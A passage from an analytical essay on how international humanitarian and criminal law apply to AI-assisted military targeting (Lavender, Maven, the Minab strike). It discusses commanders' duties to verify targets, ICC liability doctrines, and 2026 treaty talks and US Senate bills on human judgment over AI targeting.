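5. The force locates the target and confirms that it has found the right person, perhaps through a phone signal or facial recognition.

The reviewer with 20 seconds per name works only at the fourth stage. Suppose engineers in the hypothetical case find better features that halve the false-flag rate from 5% to 2.5% without missing more fighters. About 238 civilians then reach the reviewers, and if the reviewers catch only 20% of them, 190 remain. With the old features, the reviewers would have to triple their success rate to 60% to get down to the same number.

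Some improvements in accuracy bring a military disadvantage. If a force requires a closer match before the system flags anyone, it will miss more fighters. Wolf imagines a case in which 99% of those who match every feature are targets, but only half of all targets match every feature. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. A force is therefore more likely to be obliged to halve its errors when two flags in ten are wrong than when one in a hundred is.

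Wolf also distinguishes two kinds of human check. A reviewer can look at the system's own data and judge whether the result seems plausible, or can check a feature that the system has not used. The reported check that a person on Lavender's list was male is of the second kind, but it is very weak because it cannot clear a man whom the system has wrongly flagged.

An officer in the field seldom chooses the features or the threshold, so it is awkward to judge these precautions by asking what that officer should have done. The senior commander's duties are part of the answer. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia wrote, in a passage Wolf quotes, that a commander must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system". This suggests that the senior commander who adopts a system should make sure that someone tests it and that the results reach its users. The officer who approves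 a strike can then reasonably rely on those results, but only under the conditions the tests covered.

### Explanations or a good test record

Many AI systems cannot show users why they flagged a target. The law professor Scott Sullivan is among those who argue for explainability, meaning that users can see the grounds for an output. The basic argument is that officers cannot challenge grounds they cannot see. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that opacity has other causes besides unreadable model reasoning. Users may also lack information about the data, face military or commercial secrecy, or have no time or training to investigate.

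One counterargument is that commanders have always relied on things they could not explain, from radar sets to the hunches of experienced analysts, so good performance in realistic tests may be enough to justify relying on a system. Pfaff, who works at the US Army War College, accepts this for software that classifies objects such as enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check the answer and engineers can retrain the model if it is wrong. He does not accept it for plans or for predictions of what an enemy intends, because nobody can know the right answer in advance and people may still dispute it afterwards.

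There is usually a fact of the matter about whether someone belongs to an armed group, but testers may have no reliable way to discover it. Sources reported that Lavender was 90% accurate, but that figure is only as reliable as the judgment of the staff who checked the sample. Human Rights Watch also says that tests give only a partial picture of how AI systems fail, and that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. A good test record is therefore a stronger reason to rely on a vehicle detector than on a score for how likely a person is to belong to an armed group.

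Some of the studies in *Human-AI Complementarity* found that written explanations helped non-experts spot disinformation but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. A list of the records behind a recommendation, with their dates and origins, may be more useful to a commander than an explanation of the model's reasoning. In the Minab case, staff could have questioned the age of the database entry that officials blame even if they knew nothing about how Maven ranks targets.

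### Who created the hurry

Lack of time can excuse a commander who skips a check. The US Law of War Manual recognises that proportionality depends in practice on "the time available to make decisions and to take precautions". Megan Ezekannagha's Lieber Institute article contrasts two kinds of artillery mission. When enemy guns are firing, a commander may have to act on incomplete information and can lawfully take fewer precautions if acting in good faith. When staff plan a strike in advance, they can study patterns of activity and validate the target, so the law expects more of them.

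Human Rights Watch argues that if a military chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves less time for verification, it cannot use the lack of time to excuse a failure to verify. This is an advocacy group's reading of the law, and the group also wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. But the argument does not depend on the moratorium, and it fits the meaning of "feasible", because a higher daily quota from headquarters does not by itself make a check impracticable.

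But attackers sometimes have sound military reasons to hurry even when they choose the moment, since a surprise attack may destroy missile launchers before anyone can fire them. Military considerations count towards what is feasible. It is therefore better to ask, for each target, what the attacker would have lost by waiting. A mobile launcher may be gone in an hour, whereas a building that has been on file for years will probably still be there next week. The pace of the opening strikes on Iran could justify a quick decision about the launcher, but it does not by itself explain why the building had to be on the first day's list.

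The same reasoning applies to the 925 flags. Instead of settling for five hours of review, a force with too few analysts for 460 hours can assign more people, raise the threshold or postpone strikes that can wait.

### Could the law require a commander to use AI?

A commander who does without AI may also have to justify the choice. Schmitt thinks systems such as Gospel and Lavender make staff less likely to miss intelligence, and considers it "at least arguable" that failing to use them would in some circumstances breach the duty to take feasible precautions.

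Ezekannagha writes that the law does not mandate any specific technology, but she thinks that using AI can be a feasible precaution. Her point about ignoring available information applies to any system an army has already fielded. So an army does not break the law merely because it has never bought such software, but one that has it may need a reason for not using it.

Poor performance would be a good reason to do without an AI recommendation. Wolf treats the choice between human and AI-assisted methods as a precaution in its own right, so if the slower human method flags fewer civilians by mistake, the law may require a force to use it. The same reasoning should apply when the AI-assisted method makes fewer such mistakes. A duty to use the early version of Maven to identify tanks would have been implausible, because human analysts did it better. The case for a duty would be much stronger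 if a system had beaten analysts in realistic tests.

The duty to verify applies to targets that a force plans to attack, and does not require commanders to find more. Schmitt's argument is therefore most convincing for tools that check a proposed target against recent images, no-strike lists and public maps. If such a tool is reliable, already installed and takes a few minutes, a commander who skips it before bombing a building on an old target list will struggle to argue that the check was not feasible.

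## Could courts or states change the standard?

A commander who fails the reasonable commander test has broken IHL but may not have committed a war crime. In October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building held by the Taliban. US military investigators found that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people but did not treat the attack as a war crime, because the investigators concluded that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. Criminal courts may get few chances to reshape the standard, since many of the mistakes that would test it are not crimes.

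### What a prosecutor has to prove

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

Two war crimes in Article 8 of the Rome Statute matter most for targeting: intentionally directing an attack against civilians, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated. Additional Protocol I sets a lower threshold, prohibiting attacks whose expected harm is "excessive", so some disproportionate attacks are unlawful without being crimes at the ICC. The court's Elements of Crimes, which help judges apply these definitions, add that the accused must personally have made the judgment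 about excess. The Statute makes disproportionate attacks a crime only in international armed conflicts.

Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element of the crime, and the mistake need not be reasonable. An honest but careless belief that a school is a barracks fails the reasonable commander test, yet it can still be a defence at the ICC. Carelessness matters there mainly as evidence, because judges may not believe an officer who claims to have missed something obvious.

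*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) opens with a hypothetical in which an AI system flags a building as a weapons store because of its size, heat signature and pattern of activity. Missiles hit it within minutes, and it turns out to be a shelter for displaced families. Suppose we add a colonel who approved the strike after looking at the recommendation for twenty seconds, although there was time to check further. The result at the ICC would depend on what the colonel believed.

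| The colonel's state of mind | Under IHL | At the ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the building was a weapons store and expected no civilians | Unlawful, because a feasible check was skipped | No crime, because the mistake negates intent and knowledge |
| Suspected that it might be a shelter and did not look | Unlawful | Doubtful |
| Knew that it was only a shelter | Unlawful | Guilty of attacking civilians |
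| Believed it held weapons but knew that many families were inside | Unlawful if the expected harm was excessive | Guilty only if the colonel knew the harm would be clearly excessive |

Courts have the most discretion in the doubtful case, where a commander suspects that a target is civilian but does not check. In *Galić*, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness was enough to make an attack on civilians "wilful", as that crime required. ICC judges have interpreted Article 30 more narrowly. Their 2014 appeal judgment against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga required virtual certainty that the consequence would follow. The older tribunal might therefore have convicted such a commander, while the ICC might acquit. This difference also matters for the strike at Minab, where the UN mission found that the lapse "went beyond mere negligence". But neither Iran nor the United States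 has joined the Rome Statute, so the ICC could not take up that strike unless, for example, Iran accepted its jurisdiction.

An AI-assisted strike can also raise a question of criminal liability when the software was right. In October 2023 an Israeli strike killed Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander whose location an AI tool had estimated from his phone calls. Scharf and Bazzy recount that more than 125 civilians died, and that officers had approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would require destroying several apartment buildings. A prosecutor would focus more on the civilian deaths the officers expected and on Biari's military importance than on how they found him.

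A harder case is a commander who knows that one name in ten on a list is wrong and orders attacks on thousands of names. That commander can be virtually certain that some of the dead will be civilians selected by mistake, and a prosecutor could argue that this satisfies Article 30. The defence would answer that every army knows some of its attacks will go wrong, and that knowing an average is different from knowing that a particular person is a civilian. On the present wording, the defence has the stronger argument unless the commander also had reason to doubt the particular name.

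### Command responsibility when nobody below committed a crime

Command responsibility can make a military commander liable without intent. Under Article 28, it is enough that the commander "should have known" that forces under their effective control were committing crimes, or were about to, and failed to take reasonable measures. This does not solve the problem, because *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* describes command responsibility as responsibility for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, which means a subordinate must have committed one.

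The general adopted the system, demanded more targets and never asked for test results. But if the colonel honestly believed that the shelter was a weapons store, the colonel committed no crime, so the general has no subordinate's crime to answer for. The general could be liable if the colonel knew about the families and attacked anyway, and the general had ignored reports of similar strikes. The general's negligence could be equally bad in both cases. The software cannot count as the subordinate who committed the crime, because it has no intent and the ICC can try only human beings.

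The International Criminal Court may still consider AI-assisted attacks. In November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant. One allegation is that they were responsible, as civilian superiors, for intentionally directing attacks against civilians. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) suggests that the case could let judges examine warfare with AI, but only if it survives enforcement problems and challenges to jurisdiction. Even then, it would be a poor test of negligent command, because Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires that civilian superiors knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

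### Digital subordinates and strict liability

Michael Scharf, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, and Isabelle Bazzy, a law student there, want judges to adapt existing doctrines without waiting for a treaty. They would treat a decision-support system as a "digital subordinate". A commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to ensure the system is properly designed, tested and updated. The duty to intervene would require monitoring the system and being able to override it. Discipline would fall on the people behind the system, because punishing software achieves nothing. They would also count developers and procurement officers as commanders of a kind, since these people set the thresholds and choose the data.

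Their other proposal, for "digital co-perpetrators", relies on accessory liability. In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to crimes in the village of Bogoro. He had supplied weapons and helped prepare the attack. Scharf and Bazzy argue that a person who knowingly contributes to a high-risk targeting system could likewise be an accessory to the war crimes that result. The best argument for the proposal is that it would remove an incentive for officers and engineers to remain ignorant of how their systems work.

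The legal analogy to Katanga is weaker. The provision used against him, Article 25(3)(d), applies to contributions to a crime by "a group of persons acting with a common purpose". The contributor must aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. Katanga contributed to an attack by fighters who meant to kill villagers. Staff who want to destroy a weapons store and hit a shelter by mistake have no such purpose, and calling the software a co-perpetrator doesn't give them one. Scharf and Bazzy also extend liability at one point to people who "should have known" what their contribution enabled, which is a lower standard than Article 25(3)(d) sets.

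The "digital subordinate" idea faces similar problems. A developer at a private company usually cannot discipline soldiers or stop an attack, so they probably lack the effective control that Article 28 requires. Defence lawyers would also invoke Article 22, which forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. The ICC's record is another reason for caution. Its first conviction for command responsibility, of the Congolese politician and militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, ended in an acquittal on appeal in 2018, partly because the majority thought the trial judges had been unrealistic about what he could do from another country.

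Strict liability would go further, by removing the need to prove intent, knowledge or even negligence. It is attractive because prosecutors may be unable to reconstruct what a system did on the day of an attack, particularly if engineers have changed it since, and because responsibility may be spread over dozens of people. Scharf and Bazzy discuss a version by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake that builds on joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine the Yugoslavia tribunal used to convict members of a group for other members' crimes. Scharf and Bazzy object that even the doctrine's broadest form required the crimes to be foreseeable. The Rome Statute omits that form, and the tribunal for Khmer Rouge crimes in Cambodia held that it was not part of customary law in 1975.

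They add that strict liability would need a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute, while states are reluctant to accept new limits and might use negotiations to weaken the old ones. There is also an objection in principle that a commander who made every feasible check would be as guilty as one who made none. Strict liability would therefore abolish the reasonable commander standard for these cases.

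### Suppliers and state responsibility

The title of *Contemporary accomplices* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, indicates that lawyers have begun to ask whether people who supply targeting systems could be accomplices. The ICC could try executives or engineers but not a company. For ordinary aiding and abetting, Article 25(3)(c) requires them to have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Selling a tool that an army later misuses would rarely meet that test, but continuing to supply it to a unit known to be deliberately attacking civilians would be a stronger case, especially under the knowledge-based rule applied to Katanga.

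State responsibility is a separate question, and a more promising one for errors that no single person intended. In *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), which is mainly about autonomous weapons, Marta Bo argues that targeting errors tend to be chains of human and machine errors. She would look for accountability across the whole system. International law already allows this for states. The analyst who left a record out of date, the office that bought the software and the officer who approved the strike all act for the same state, so their failures can together violate its duty to verify. State responsibility doesn't require proof of a crime, and the remedy is reparation, including compensation.

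It is difficult to find a court that can rule on the standard. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, and governments often settle before it rules. Iran sued the United States there in 1989 over the airliner that the *Vincennes* had shot down. The two states settled in 1996, so the court never ruled on whether the crew's mistake had been reasonable. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims without admitting liability.

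### What governments mean by human judgment

States can also change what they expect of commanders through their own policies. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, calls for weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the setting, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander might exercise it by deciding when to switch on a missile-defence system that then fires by itself.

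Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. NATO's 2021 principles include "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They cover military AI in general, including decision support as well as weapons. Under any of these formulas, someone would still have to judge from the circumstances whether the colonel's twenty seconds were enough, as the reasonable commander standard already requires.

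Supporters of "meaningful human control" want a firmer requirement, though they have not agreed on a definition. The main forum for negotiating one has been a UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2025 Brazil delivered a statement there for 42 countries. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the group called the chair's draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said it was ready to begin negotiating. The draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the vocabulary of both camps. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported negotiating on the basis of the chair's work.

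Even a strong treaty on this basis might do little about Maven or Lavender. The GGE's mandate covers "lethal autonomous weapon systems", which leaves out decision support as long as an officer decides whether to attack. One could argue that the mandate also covers a system whose user approves everything in seconds, because that person has left the selection to the machine. States that dislike the treaty would have good reason to reject that reading, and some supporters might also reject it, since it would bring their own intelligence software into the negotiations.

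### The Geneva talks and the military AI summits

The GGE finished its work in September 2026 with a text that all 128 states in the convention accepted. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported that the Dutch chair welcomed the text as a breakthrough. Løvold calls it heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

The convention's review conference in November then had to decide what to do with the text. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count. But the conference works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Løvold, who favours a treaty, says the proposal was weakened during the last night. A "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.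 Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30 in the morning. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) includes both that assessment and a news report that the United States was among those opposed to a mandate for a binding ban. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. The critics' reading is closer to the agreed wording. States now have a task, but Russia or the United States can still keep it from producing a treaty.

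Other forums cover decision support but have less power. The REAIM summits on responsible military AI produce political declarations that are not legally binding. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration that affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, testing and training. The United States and China declined to sign, although the United States had endorsed the previous summit's document in Seoul in 2024. The UN also held informal exchanges on military AI in June 2026, which covered a wider subject than the GGE does but had no mandate to negotiate rules.

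### Bills in the US Congress

The most detailed proposals on decision support have come from American legislators. Several of the Senate bills of 2026 that Just Security compares would address weaknesses in how people review AI recommendations:

- Adam Schiff's bill requires a named commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Operators would have to assess whether a system's outputs comply with the law, and testers would have to include a realistic civilian presence.
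- Kirsten Gillibrand's bill sends uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for additional review.
- Mark Kelly's bill requires the military to keep records of targeting decisions.
- A bill by Kelly and Tom Cotton orders a study of how AI affects the skills of the people who use it.

Elissa Slotkin's bill uses the comparison with human error rates only as a condition for waiving its ban on autonomous weapons using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The defence secretary could waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances. The comparison would not apply to a system like Maven when a person approves the strike. The Senate's version of the annual defence authorization act keeps the ban but removes the waiver, including the comparison.

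That version does cover AI used in targeting. Section 1647 would require that systems let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", including by supervising and stopping the system. The military would have to train personnel to question and override outputs, and record failures in a repository. In the House version, section 1524 would extend Directive 3000.09 to software that supports or recommends decisions about force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change". In the same article, retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender supports oversight but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improves.

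None of the Senate bills settles how much time or independent information a reviewer needs. Just Security also finds that they largely neglect both target development, where the reported error at Minab arose, and the pace of operations. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, an average of 425 a day. Requiring that a human be able to stop each strike might not slow that pace.

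An American statute cannot amend IHL, and other states could regard its requirements as national policy. But it could change how the test applies to American officers. A commander who was trained on a system's known failures and had a way to override it would find it harder to argue that approving its recommendations without checking them was reasonable. How much of the proposal becomes law depends on negotiations between the House and Senate, which usually vote on a compromise in December or January.
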